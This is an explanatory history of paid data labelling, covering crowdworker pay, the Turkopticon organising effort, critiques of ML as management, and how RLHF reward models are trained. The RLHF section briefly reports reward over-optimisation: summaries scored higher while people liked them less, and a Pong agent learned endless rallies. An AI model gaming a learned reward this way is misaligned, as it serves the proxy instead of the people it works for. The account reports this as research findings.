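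In Irani (2025), *Turkopticon*, Stanley recalls having bills to pay and no transport in a rural area where the coal industry was declining, and says she had no other choice. Semuels (2018) reported that many people in places where other jobs had disappeared could find only this kind of work. Closing the platform would have made such workers worse off, at least at first.

However, a worker with few alternatives is also less able to refuse a low price. Accepting a task shows that the worker preferred it to the other options, but the requester might still have been willing to pay five times as much. Dube's estimates suggest that many requesters could have paid more and still come out ahead. They don't show how many tasks would have disappeared under a particular minimum price, though some surely would have, because a requester won't pay five cents for a label that is worth two cents to them.

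The defence is even weaker for rejected work. A worker who accepts a two-cent task has agreed to the price, but not to going unpaid while the requester keeps the answer. Flexible hours don't make up for losing that pay, which was the complaint workers raised most often when researchers asked.

### Turkopticon and Dynamo

In 2008 Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, who were entering graduate school, posted a task asking workers what a "Workers' Bill of Rights" should contain. Of the 67 people who answered, 35 said that requesters regularly rejected work unfairly and 26 wanted faster payment. Only seven explicitly mentioned a minimum wage or a minimum payment per task.

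Irani and Silberman used the answers to design Turkopticon, a website and browser extension launched in January 2009. It let workers rate requesters on how well they communicated and paid, how fairly they judged work and how promptly they approved it. The ratings appeared beside each requester's name in Amazon's list of tasks, giving many workers their first easy way to check a requester before accepting a task.

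Dolores Labs, a crowdsourcing company, paid workers for the first 300 reviews, expecting good requesters like itself to benefit. It later changed its name to CrowdFlower and ended up with more low ratings than any other requester. In 2012 Christopher Otey, a worker in Oregon, sued CrowdFlower, arguing that it controlled the work so closely that he was legally an employee and entitled to the minimum wage. According to the complaint, one of the company's founders had said publicly that many of its workers earned $2 to $3 an hour. The two sides settled in July 2015.

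By January 2016 Turkopticon had 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters. Silberman and Irani describe a 2014 experiment by three economists, who found that effective hourly pay was about 40 per cent higher with well-rated requesters than with others. The well-rated requesters also attracted workers nearly twice as fast, which suggests that workers cared more about a requester's reputation than about an extra cent or two.

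The difference in pay shows that the ratings helped workers find better requesters, not that they made requesters pay more. A worker earning the median $1.77 an hour would make $2.48 after a 40 per cent increase. Some requesters did say that the prospect of bad reviews affected how they treated workers. The ratings were also hard to compare, because an Indian worker might consider $2 an hour generous and an American might not. In 2013 Irani and Silberman worried that Turkopticon was helping to legitimise Mechanical Turk by making it safer, while Amazon changed nothing.

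Dynamo, a Stanford University project, was meant to help workers act together. Workers used it to campaign for guidelines on how academic requesters should pay and treat them. Irani, who took part, recalls that some workers were afraid to discuss organising on the existing forums. Forum users disagreed sharply about what a good worker should expect, and arguments could grow into what they called "mega-drama".

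Guidelines gave well-meaning researchers a standard to follow, but workers could not enforce them. Turkopticon's own guidelines ask requesters to pay at least a minimum rate, estimate task times properly and state in advance why they might reject work, according to *Ethics of Data Work* (Yang, Strippel and colleagues, 2025). Some funders went further. Russell Sage set a minimum wage for the crowdsourced work it paid for, according to Dube and colleagues.

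### Workers take over the organising

Turkopticon had 20,000 workers using it each month at its peak. But after ten years the ratings had not led to an organised movement, and the volunteers who ran the site were worn out. In 2019 Irani found grant money and invited all past and current contributors to a series of workshops. Forty workers took part, and some formed a committee to run the project, with Stanley as its first lead organiser. Only workers could vote on important decisions.

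Workers surveyed by the committee in 2020 overwhelmingly agreed that mass rejections, in which a requester refuses to pay for a whole batch, were a problem. Stanley had once done about 80 simple tasks for a new requester, who rejected them all. The lost pay was usually small, but the damage to a worker's approval rate could last. After 80 rejections, someone with 1,000 approved tasks and no earlier rejections would fall to 92.6 per cent, too low for a requester who requires 95 per cent, while someone with 100,000 would still be above 99.9 per cent.

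In 2021 the committee started a petition asking Amazon to limit how many rejections from one requester could count against a worker, for example to ten a day. Under that limit, the newer worker would have stayed at 99 per cent. The organisers accepted that some workers did bad work, so they did not ask Amazon to end rejections. The petition gathered a few thousand signatures, and Amazon met the committee but made no commitment.

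The following year a requester called AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks. The lost pay came to only $700, but each rejection also counted against a worker's approval rate. Six months later, according to Turkopticon, Amazon acknowledged that the rejections were a mistake caused by faulty code. It still refused to compensate the workers and said it could not remove the rejections from their records.

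The campaign did not achieve its demands, and American competition law limited what else workers could try. It treats independent contractors as separate businesses, so an agreement among them on prices could count as price-fixing. The committee did gain regular contact with Amazon's staff and sent them a weekly report on requesters with low approval rates. In 2024 it extended its work to data workers on all platforms.

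### Suspended accounts

The committee had more success helping individual workers who lost their accounts. Amazon used software to look for signs of fraud, such as one person with two accounts or several people sharing one. A worker might learn of Amazon's suspicions only after finding their account suspended, which cut them off from new tasks and any earnings still in the account.

Irani describes a case in which the software suspended a mother and son who shared an internet address because they worked from the same house. Amazon said the rule protected social scientists from people who took the same study twice. Repeat participation is a real problem for researchers, but two people living in the same house is not evidence of it. After Turkopticon's organisers took the case to a manager, Amazon restored the mother's account and gave her a $10 gift card for two weeks of lost earnings.

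Some workers did share accounts. Amazon turned down many applicants in India without giving reasons, and some of them worked in shifts on another person's account and divided the pay. This broke the rules, but their labels may have been good. Irani argues that Amazon had little reason to be careful about suspensions because it had more willing workers than it needed. She suggests that companies compensate wrongly suspended workers based on their past earnings.

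Nobody outside Amazon knows how often the software was wrong. Irani's account of how it worked relies partly on patents, which show what the company considered doing but not necessarily what it did. Her examples come from workers who asked for help from Turkopticon, which she co-founded, so they can't show how common mistakes were. They do show that Amazon made some, and that workers could have trouble getting them corrected without an organisation's help.

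### What research ethics codes require

Most research ethics codes still don't mention crowdsourced labelling. Yang and colleagues reviewed the codes of several academic associations in 2025 and found only one clear rule on pay. It came from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which tells researchers who use crowdsourcing or contract workers to respect the minimum hourly rate in the region where the work is done. The Association of Internet Researchers notes that platforms often pay poorly, but gives no specific advice. The main code of the Association for Computing Machinery covers the well-being of "all workers" without mentioning people who label data.

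Even the NeurIPS rule is hard to apply to work paid by the task. A researcher has to know where the workers live and estimate how long the task will take people who are new to it. Readers often can't check whether a researcher followed the rule, because many papers that use crowdworkers don't report the pay.

Yang and colleagues, who include two members of Turkopticon, propose broader principles. They ask researchers to pay a living wage that covers the time spent reading instructions, and not to deny workers pay because a task was unclear or contained errors. A worker who completes 90 or 95 per cent of a task correctly could receive partial payment instead of a rejection. The principles are voluntary, and the group hopes to persuade academic associations to add them to their codes.

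## The argument that machine learning is a form of management, 2013 to 2026

Most of the people who hired crowdworkers for machine learning were researchers and programmers, but they faced an employer's problems, such as fair pay and rejected work. Several scholars have argued that they were also managers, because much machine-learning work consists of specifying, dividing, checking and paying for other people's judgements. This argument contains several claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others. Some scholars hold that requesters turned the management of staff into software, or that annotators took over work engineers used to do. Others say that published accounts of datasets left out the labour, or that clients impose categories that annotators can't challenge.

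*Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) reviews theories of how employers control work. One, by Richard Edwards, divides control into direction, evaluation and discipline. A factory foreman, for example, tells people what to do, inspects the result and punishes poor work. Requesters on Mechanical Turk directed workers through instructions, evaluated them with gold questions and votes, and could discipline them by rejecting answers. In Edwards's terms, requesters were managing these workers, even though the law treated the workers as independent contractors.

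### Staffing and discipline as code

Irani made the earliest of these arguments in *The cultural work of microwork*, which first appeared online in 2013. She had spent four years around the industry as both participant and observer, interviewing executives, attending three conferences and running Turkopticon with Silberman.

Irani found that a small start-up might use 60,000 workers, far too many to interview or train, so it sorted them instead. One requester posted the code-breaking game Mastermind as a task and found that the results predicted a worker's accuracy slightly better than Amazon's approval rate did. At a meetup, young engineers joked that they would block anyone who correctly answered a question about cricket, to catch Indian workers who had misreported their location.

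Crowdsourcing companies and requesters also used software to discipline workers. The founder of one crowdsourcing company, whom Irani calls Rick, told her that "you have to set up incentives right so everyone is aligned", and that he did this "not by yelling at them". In practice, setting up incentives meant paying less, or nothing, for answers that failed an automatic check. Dahn Tamir, the large-scale requester who thought workers' e-mails too expensive to read, said that the whole process had to run "on autopilot".

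Irani also argued that this arrangement let requesters see themselves as inventors rather than employers. Tamir liked being able to experiment, because a badly designed batch cost him only a few dollars. "When I was wrong, it really didn't matter," he said. Programmers nicknamed Mechanical Turk "the Human API", after the sets of commands through which one program uses another.

When Mechanical Turk opened in 2005, the blogger Stig Hammond told a story about how his office came to call a colleague the "Human API". Software that handled incoming e-mail had broken down and wasn't worth repairing, so Hammond asked Wamique, a promising member of the support staff, to read each message and file the attachment by hand. Hammond felt bad about giving a colleague such mindless work. In Irani's reading, Mechanical Turk removed this discomfort by sending the dull work to people the office would never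 meet.

Companies also had a financial reason to describe themselves as technology companies. At an industry panel that Irani attended, the head of a start-up asked whether the company was a labour business or a software business. An investor replied that software had a "higher multiplier" and added, "I was hoping it was a technology company and not a labor company." Investors estimate a company's worth by multiplying a figure such as its revenue by this multiplier. A company with $10 million in annual revenue would be worth $80 million at a multiplier of eight, but $20 million at a multiplier of two.

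Later interviews give some support to Irani's view of how requesters saw themselves. For *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), Rothschild, Wang and colleagues interviewed 52 requesters, 46 of whom had used Mechanical Turk. The requesters called the people who did their tasks "users", "participants" or "workers", often switching between the terms. Only one said "employee", to distinguish the company's own full-time annotators from people on a platform. Requesters blamed bad data on "bad actors" but rarely wondered who had produced good data.

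They still made the decisions an employer makes, often casually. Eleven set pay at the local minimum wage for the time they expected a task to take, and two paid slightly more. Another 11 chose an amount that felt right or picked a number at random. Of those who explained how they estimated the time, 12 made a rough guess, nine asked members of their laboratory to try the task, and only three ran a formal pilot with workers.

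The choice of words is weak evidence about how requesters saw themselves. Academics normally call the people in their studies "participants", and 38 of the 52 requesters were doing research. Most of the interviewers were students who found requesters partly through their own contacts, so the requesters may not be typical. Irani's account of what requesters did is much better supported than her account of how it affected their self-image, which rests on conversations, jokes and a few memorable remarks.

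### Programs that call on people

Computer scientists had described the same practice, usually with enthusiasm. In 2010 a team that included researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Soylent, a word-processor add-in that let users send text to crowdworkers for shortening and correction, much as they would run a spelling check. One group of workers marked passages that could be improved, a second rewrote them, and a third voted on the new versions.

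A program that calls on people may wait an hour for an answer, and if it crashes and restarts, it may pay for every answer twice. TurKit, a toolkit that some of the same researchers built, saved each answer when it first arrived, so the programmer could correct a mistake in the code and rerun it without paying for the earlier answers again.

These programs contain decisions a manager would also have to make, such as how finely to divide a job and who should check whose work. *Examining Crowd Work and Gig Work Through The Historical Lens of Piecework*, by Alkhatib, Bernstein and Levi (2017), reviews many such systems, including Soylent, whose development Bernstein had led. They point out that finer division makes a system less vulnerable to one bad answer but gives each worker less context. For example, workers who saw only one paragraph edited it in a way that didn't fit the next.

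Irani and the people who built these tools largely agreed about how the programs worked, but disagreed about whether to think of the workers as staff or as part of the computer. Even a company that set out to treat workers better could see them as part of the computer. Prayag Narula founded MobileWorks to offer crowd work at a more ethical wage than Mechanical Turk, but he still wanted to give programmers a workforce "as reliable as their software stack".

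### Who models the cat

Nicolas Malevé, who studies photography and computer vision, argues that machine learning also changed who does the modelling. Before, an engineer who wanted a program to recognise a cat's face had to describe one, perhaps as a circle with two triangles for ears and two smaller circles for eyes. The description failed if the cat turned sideways or closed its eyes, so the engineer had to add another rule. With supervised learning, the engineer collects photographs, annotators mark the ones that show cats, and the training program finds the pattern.

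On this view the annotators are implicitly writing the model, and the engineer's job shifts towards organising them. Malevé's evidence includes research on how to use annotators' time. Some teams ranked unlabelled pictures by how much a label would improve the model, so that people worked on the most useful ones first. Others had software label the easy pictures and sent only the doubtful ones to people. In one experiment, workers saw a rapid stream of images and had about a tenth of a second to judge each one.

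Andrej Karpathy, whose trial on ImageNet produced the human error rate usually cited, reached a similar conclusion from inside the field. In a 2017 essay he described neural networks as a new kind of software, which developers write mostly by collecting, cleaning and extending labelled datasets. He counted the labellers among the programmers, which gave them more credit than most requesters did, although crowdworkers could not choose the program's purpose and often did not know it.

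One way to estimate how much annotators contribute to a model is to measure how far their labels narrow down the possibilities. A label that picks one of 1,000 equally likely categories carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information. The labels for the 1.28 million training photographs in the 2012 ImageNet competition therefore carried at most 12.8 million bits, or about 1.6 megabytes. That is roughly a fifth of a bit for each of AlexNet's 60 million parameters.

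A single worker's vote supplied even less, because it only said whether a photograph belonged to a category that the software had already proposed. If a share p of the candidates are correct, a perfectly reliable yes-or-no answer carries an average of

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. In ImageNet's mammal categories, where 26 per cent of the candidates showed the right animal, this comes to 0.83 bits. For the fanaloka, at 1 per cent, it is only 0.08, because the answer was nearly always no.

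These figures show that a worker passed on very little of what they knew. Someone who clicks on a photograph of a cat doesn't explain how they recognised it, so the network has to find its own method. The figures don't measure how important the labels were. A network with no labels might separate cats from dogs, but it would have no way to learn which group people call cats. Saying that annotators modelled the cat overstates their contribution, because the categories came from WordNet and the candidate photographs from search engines.

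Malevé's claim fits somewhat better with datasets that workers wrote themselves. SNLI's workers wrote sentences as well as supplying labels, and models learned their writing habits well enough to predict many labels from only one sentence in each pair.

### What the accounts of ImageNet left out

*On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2021) examined 15 papers, talks, slides and articles, most of them by ImageNet's creators, to study how researchers described the work behind the dataset. Li called Mechanical Turk a "Godsend", and the creators praised the workers as "heroes" but did not name them as contributors or report their pay. The creators reported how many countries the workers came from, but not which countries had the most workers.

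Denton and colleagues connect these omissions to an assumption that everybody sees a picture in the same way. If they do, it hardly matters who labels it, and there is little reason to record who did. In one talk, Li showed a description that a student had written after seeing a picture for a fraction of a second. She told the audience that the student was "not special", and people laughed. ImageNet's voting rule, which counted every worker equally, rested on much the same assumption.

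The creators gave the workers some attention, reporting how many had taken part and explaining the voting in detail. In slides from 2010, Li even asked whether the team was "exploiting chained prisoners", next to a cartoon of one. Li defended the practice with survey figures suggesting that most workers already had full-time jobs and used the site for extra money, usually earning less than $100 a week.

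Some of the omissions also have ordinary explanations. Nobody could easily list 49,000 contributors whom Amazon identified only by strings of letters and numbers, and Denton and colleagues note that students who clean data often go without credit too. Leaving out pay is harder to excuse, since it would have taken one sentence to report, and the SQuAD paper did report it in 2016. Reporting where workers lived would also have helped later researchers judge whose view of a picture the labels represented.

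Denton and colleagues acknowledge that they used no texts by the people who labelled the photographs, mainly because few exist. Their evidence therefore concerns how scientists described the work, and we can't learn from it whether the workers felt overlooked.

### Who decides what a category means

The strongest fieldwork concerns companies that annotate data for other organisations. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two of them. Earlier research had mostly treated annotators' personal views as the source of biased labels. Miceli and her colleagues found that the interests and priorities of people higher up did much to shape the work, and that categories were "vertically imposed" on annotators. People at the companies generally accepted this as normal and often presented the meaning of a label as a technical matter.

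*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) studies three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, using 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews with workers, managers and requesters. The instructions presented the requesters' view of the world as fact, and workers who depended on the income obeyed them. "Dispositif" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for an arrangement of language, practices and objects that maintains a power relation.

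*Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds the example of race and gender. American technology companies often take these categories from official forms, such as the census, for legal and policy reasons, then send them to annotators in countries where people may classify one another quite differently. The requester decides what each category means, and annotators seldom have a way to question the definition. The paper is theoretical and brings together other people's findings, and most of its authors worked at Google.

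If these scholars are right, recruiting a more varied group of annotators won't change a dataset much when everyone has to follow the same instructions. In experiments by Parmar and colleagues, people copied the wording of the examples they saw, which also suggests that instructions have a strong effect. But the fieldwork doesn't show how often annotators would have chosen different categories, or how much the finished models would have changed.

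Somebody has to define the categories, because a dataset in which every annotator used a private definition of "dog" would be useless. But problems arise when annotators can see that a category doesn't fit the world it is supposed to describe. A worker who saw ImageNet's category "kleptomaniac" could accept or reject photographs but had no obvious way to object to the category itself. Requesters could easily add an option to report a bad question and still make the final decision themselves.

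### Piecework and scientific management

Scientists were dividing up mental work long before electronic computers. In the nineteenth century the astronomer George Airy needed tables that sailors could use to find their position from the stars. Alkhatib and his colleagues describe how he broke the calculations into steps that required only basic mathematics, sent them to young men by post and paid for each completed piece. Two people did each calculation and a third compared the results. Airy dismissed his "computers" when they reached 23, and they had so little contact with one another that they could hardly organise.

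| | Airy's computers | Factory piecework | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | Long calculations into simple arithmetic | Goods into repeated operations | Datasets into short questions |
| Checking it | Two people calculate and another compares | Inspectors and foremen | Votes, gold questions and time records |
| Paying for it | By the calculation | By the item | By the approved answer |
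| Contact between workers | Very little | Often a shared workplace | Mostly forums outside the platform |

Frederick Taylor, an American engineer, turned the division of factory work into a system he called scientific management. His followers timed each movement with a stopwatch, chose the fastest method and told workers to use it. Planning moved from the workshop to a separate office. In the 1970s Harry Braverman argued that this separation of planning from doing took away workers' skill and gave managers control. In *The Digital Division of Labor*, Ellmer calls Mechanical Turk a reinvention of Taylor's method, because requesters design the whole process and workers see only small standard pieces of it.

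Software lets requesters take some of this further than Taylor could. Alkhatib and colleagues point out that requesters can record every click and keystroke and rearrange a digital assembly line by changing a few lines of code. Algorithms also do much of the work of foremen, who knew the workers and might make allowances for someone who was ill or had misunderstood an order. An automatic check makes allowances only for cases that a programmer anticipated.

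However, the comparison fails on one important point, because Taylor prescribed how people should move, while most requesters on Mechanical Turk didn't care how a worker reached an answer. As Ellmer notes, they set a time limit and judged the result. A requester who pays only for approved answers doesn't have to make sure that people keep working, as an employer who pays by the day does, because workers earn nothing extra for working slowly or searching for the next task.

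Crowdworkers also had less power than factory workers to stop the work. In 1888 the women and girls who made matches in London went on strike, partly because their employer had been docking their pay. Strikers at a factory could stand at the gate and persuade others not to go in. A worker who refused a task on Mechanical Turk could not prevent someone else from taking it a moment later.

Qin and Cheon report that later scholars criticised Braverman for romanticising traditional crafts and treating workers as passive. An account of data labelling could make the same mistakes. Labelling photographs was never a skilled trade that Mechanical Turk broke up, although annotation for the Penn Treebank, done by people with graduate training in linguistics, was closer to one. The people who rated requesters and ran Turkopticon were hardly passive.

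The history still helps predict where paid tasks will cause trouble. Piecework suited jobs an inspector could measure quickly but worked badly for others, because people paid by the item have a reason to put quantity ahead of quality. A requester can check a typed brand name at a glance, but judging a logo or an explanation takes much longer, and two honest judges may disagree.

### How much of machine learning the argument covers

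One objection is that all large scientific projects delegate work. If dividing and checking other people's work makes someone a manager, then Airy was a manager too, and management is not specific to machine learning.

The best reply is that labels are often harder to check than the sums Airy delegated, where he could have found a mistake by repeating the calculation. Irani quotes Peter Cohen, then a director at Amazon's web-services division, who described an accurate answer as "the most plural judgment", meaning the one that most people gave. Developers train a model on such judgements and usually test it on more of them, so a badly organised labelling project can distort both the model and the measure of its success. The errors in ImageNet's validation set were partly of this kind. Machine learning isn't unique in relying on judgements that are hard to check, since doctors and historians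 do too.

The argument is much weaker as an account of how models improve. AlexNet's win and most of the later progress in the ImageNet competition came from network design and computing power rather than better labels, and people don't normally describe network design as management.

Learning from unlabelled text raises another difficulty for the argument. A language model spends most of its early training predicting the next word of existing text. The label yᵢ in the formula for supervised learning is then the next word, so a passage of 1,000 words supplies 999 labelled examples. People wrote those words, but nobody working on the model told them what to write, checked it or decided whether to pay them. Whether developers owe these writers something is a serious question, but it concerns the use of their writing rather than the management of their work.

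Even image recognition sometimes needs less hand labelling than ImageNet had. Denton and colleagues cite a 2016 study, which Li co-wrote, that got very good results from web photographs without carefully checked labels. Smart and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they claim that effective machine learning would be impossible without countless human annotations.

They are more convincing when they say that developers need annotators to adapt and test their models. A model can learn from web text which words tend to follow a question, but that text doesn't settle which of two answers users should get. Somebody has to write guidelines for that decision and choose the people who will make it. The argument is therefore false of machine learning in general, but largely true of the parts that depend on commissioned judgements.

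Of the claims that machine learning is a form of management, Irani's description of how requesters ran their workforce is the best supported, followed by the fieldwork on imposed categories. The criticism of how ImageNet's creators described the labour is justified on pay and credit, but they did acknowledge that the workers existed. Malevé is right that engineers came to organise annotators, though the photographs and the training procedure did much of the modelling that he credits to them.

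### Research staff or research subjects

If requesters manage crowdworkers, it seems natural to treat the workers as staff. Universities must also consider whether the workers are human subjects, because they have a duty to protect people who take part in experiments. The Common Rule, the main set of American rules on such research, generally requires researchers to consult an ethics board about any study with human subjects. Researchers can't declare a study exempt themselves, even when it qualifies for an exemption.

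The rules define a human subject as a living person "about whom" a researcher obtains information and then uses or analyses it. Colleges have interpreted this definition differently. Whittier College suggested in its guidance that interviews about things or policies, such as asking students about cafeteria menus, may not count as human-subjects research. Loyola University counted almost any published research that involved interacting with participants. Kaushik and colleagues cite a survey of 703 papers that used crowdsourcing, from leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020, of which only 14 mentioned an ethics review or an exemption.

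Their answer depends on whether information is about a worker or only comes from one. The label "dog" comes from a worker but is about a photograph. But Kaushik had run an experiment that paid one group of workers 15 cents for each question they wrote and offered another group an extra 15 cents for each question that fooled a model. The researchers wanted to know how the two pay arrangements changed what the workers wrote, so the workers were clearly subjects.

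Kaushik and colleagues argue that crowdworkers who do ordinary labelling are helping with the research and aren't its subjects. Scientists often label small datasets on their own, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves when they do. The activity is the same when a crowdworker does it. Also, if everyone who supplied information to a project counted as a subject, every laboratory assistant would be one.

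The distinction doesn't remove every risk. In one project, researchers paid people to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe replies. The workers were probably not research subjects, because the researchers wanted to learn about the chatbot. But the work could be unpleasant, and someone could later use the records to study which workers were best at being offensive. To deal with such cases, Kaushik and colleagues propose that the rules cover researchers who release data as well as those who analyse it. They also suggest that ethics boards consider related studies together, so that a team can't avoid review by collecting information about workers in one study and analysing it in the next.

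Kaushik and colleagues want employment and workplace rules to protect people who aren't research subjects. That works well for a salaried laboratory assistant. But most crowdworkers were contractors with no right to the minimum wage, so if a university stopped treating them as subjects, they could lose the protection of ethics review without gaining that of employment law. Kaushik and colleagues accept that two people can do the same work under contracts that entitle them to different things. Their comparison of crowdworkers to research staff is a good reason to count crowdworkers as part of the research team, but it doesn't settle what the team owes them.

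## How labelling became preference training, 2017 to 2022

An annotator can label a photograph with one word, such as "dog", but cannot label a request for a summary or a short story this way because many different texts would be acceptable. Developers can pay people to write good examples for a model to imitate. However, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains that imitation does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. Developers could instead write a formula that scores the model's output, as programmers do for games with points, but for most tasks nobody knows how to write one.

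People can often tell which of two attempts is better even when they can't state a rule. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such judgements, called preference comparisons, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. The researchers watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. From 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the robot learned to flip, land upright and do it again.

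Christiano and his colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than numerical scores because they found that people gave comparisons more consistently. In a separate test where a computer supplied the judgements, comparisons worked much better than exact scores for training simulated robots, but neither was consistently better for video games.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expected human feedback to help most with intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". They chose conversation as their task partly for this reason.

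### How RLHF works

A program that learns a video game may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch. In the 2017 project, people judged less than 1 per cent of what the program did. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices and scored the rest. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

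Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a score. When a reward model supplies the score, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For a language model it has three steps:

1. Annotators see two or more answers to the same prompt and say which is better.
2. A training program fits a reward model to their choices.
3. The language model answers many more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

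In the first step, annotators can also rank several answers at once. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but these aren't independent opinions, because they all come from one person's ranking for one prompt. When the team mixed the pairs as separate examples, the reward model fit the training data too closely. Keeping each prompt's pairs together solved the problem.

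The second step needs a way to turn scores into predictions about people. Developers use a formula named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5, the difference is 1, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73 per cent. Scores of 12.5 and 11.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Chess ratings work the same way, and one point on this scale equals about 174 Elo points.

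The reward model starts with poor scores and improves by supervised learning, with the annotators' choices as labels. Its error on each pair is −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the error is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if the annotator picks B. The formula has no term for who made the choice, which is a problem when groups of people consistently want different things.

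In the third step, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability that it would have given it before this training began. The number β sets the size of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 for their main models, so an answer that had become 1,000 times as likely lost 0.05 × log 1,000, or about 0.35 points.

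The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues trained several models with penalties of different sizes and asked people to judge the resulting summaries. A little training against the reward model improved the summaries. With more training, the reward model's scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with people's judgements.

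Fresh comparisons also help keep the reward model reliable. Christiano and colleagues used no such penalty but collected comparisons throughout training. When they tried collecting them only at the start, a program playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. Bai and colleagues set β at just 0.001 and suspected they didn't need the penalty at all. In the last phase of their project, they updated the models about once a week for five weeks and had annotators compare the new answers.

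Stiennon and colleagues used RLHF to train a small model to summarise posts. Annotators preferred its summaries to those the posters had written 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Annotators preferred the smallest InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. These models are small by the standards of 2026, but RLHF remains a leading method.

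### Four ways of managing annotators

The four projects all asked people to choose between outputs, but they managed those people very differently.

| Project | Annotators | Screening | Agreement with one another | Agreement with researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and games, 2017 | Contractors, number not given | None described | No figure | No figure |
| Summaries, 2020 | Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge; at least 36 people | Speed and agreement with researchers | 72% | 77% on one set of pairs, about 73% overall |
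| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40, from Upwork and Scale AI | Four tests, two of them of agreement with researchers | 73% | No figure after hiring |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | About 30 regulars from Mechanical Turk and Upwork, plus others on Mechanical Turk | Quality of their conversations | No figure | About 63% |

Upwork is a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale and Lionbridge supplied labelling services. Two people choosing at random between two outputs would agree half the time, so an agreement rate of 63 per cent is only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

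Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors short, definite rules for comparing pairs of clips of robots and games. Contractors had to "select the one in which better things happen", but could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". A guide explained what counted as better. For a robot called Ant, standing upright mattered most, and speed to the right broke ties. Contractors had to play an Atari game for five minutes before judging it.

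The researchers did not report how often contractors agreed with each other, but they compared the contractors' choices with those a computer made using each task's true score. In the robot tasks, human choices were usually between half as useful and just as useful as the computer's. For Ant they were more useful, apparently because of the instruction about standing upright. The evidence is thin, since each human result came from a single training run and one of the researchers had to judge two of the robot tasks.

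In their summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues worked closely with their annotators because those in an earlier project by several of the same researchers had tended to prefer summaries that copied from the original text. The earlier model learned to copy heavily. Its annotators thought the results were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. More comparisons from the same annotators would have reinforced the copying.

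This time the researchers first judged many pairs of summaries of Reddit posts themselves, then discussed their disagreements with a few annotators before writing instructions for a larger group. New annotators did a paid training round in which they were sometimes shown immediately which summary the researchers had preferred and why. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' judgements often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. It paid annotators by the hour, ran a chat room for them, held office hours and discussed some disagreements in video calls.

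Before seeing the original post, annotators wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguous wording. They then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Annotators had no fixed rules for trading one quality against another, so they had to learn this from practice and feedback.

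On pairs of summaries that both groups judged, annotators agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. Agreement between two people can be lower than the accuracy of either. If each independently picks the better summary 84 per cent of the time, they agree on only 73 per cent of pairs (0.84² + 0.16²).

Taking the majority choice of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. The team still usually bought one judgement per pair so that it could cover more pairs. Researchers had studied this trade-off with simulated workers in 2008.

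It is hard to tell how much the close supervision contributed to the better results, because the team had also changed the models and the way it collected comparisons. Leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model.

**InstructGPT.** Ouyang and colleagues had a broader task, because their prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers and could contain almost any request. They tested how often candidate labellers agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, with a flexible cut-off of 75 per cent for each. They also marked candidates' replies to delicate prompts out of seven. Finally, they asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech about, because the team wanted a range of knowledge but could not legally hire people by demographic group.

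Annotators who had passed these tests agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, while a separate group from the same suppliers, hired without the tests, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. The tests therefore did not produce unusually high agreement, though they were also meant to find people who could recognise harmful text. The untested group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original annotators did, so the model had not simply learned the preferences of the people who trained it.

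The instructions asked for helpful, truthful and harmless answers. They put helpfulness first while annotators were producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Annotators therefore tested the model against different priorities from those it had learned.

Small instructions to annotators could also change how the model answered. The researchers told annotators to reward answers that expressed uncertainty, and suspected that this was why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

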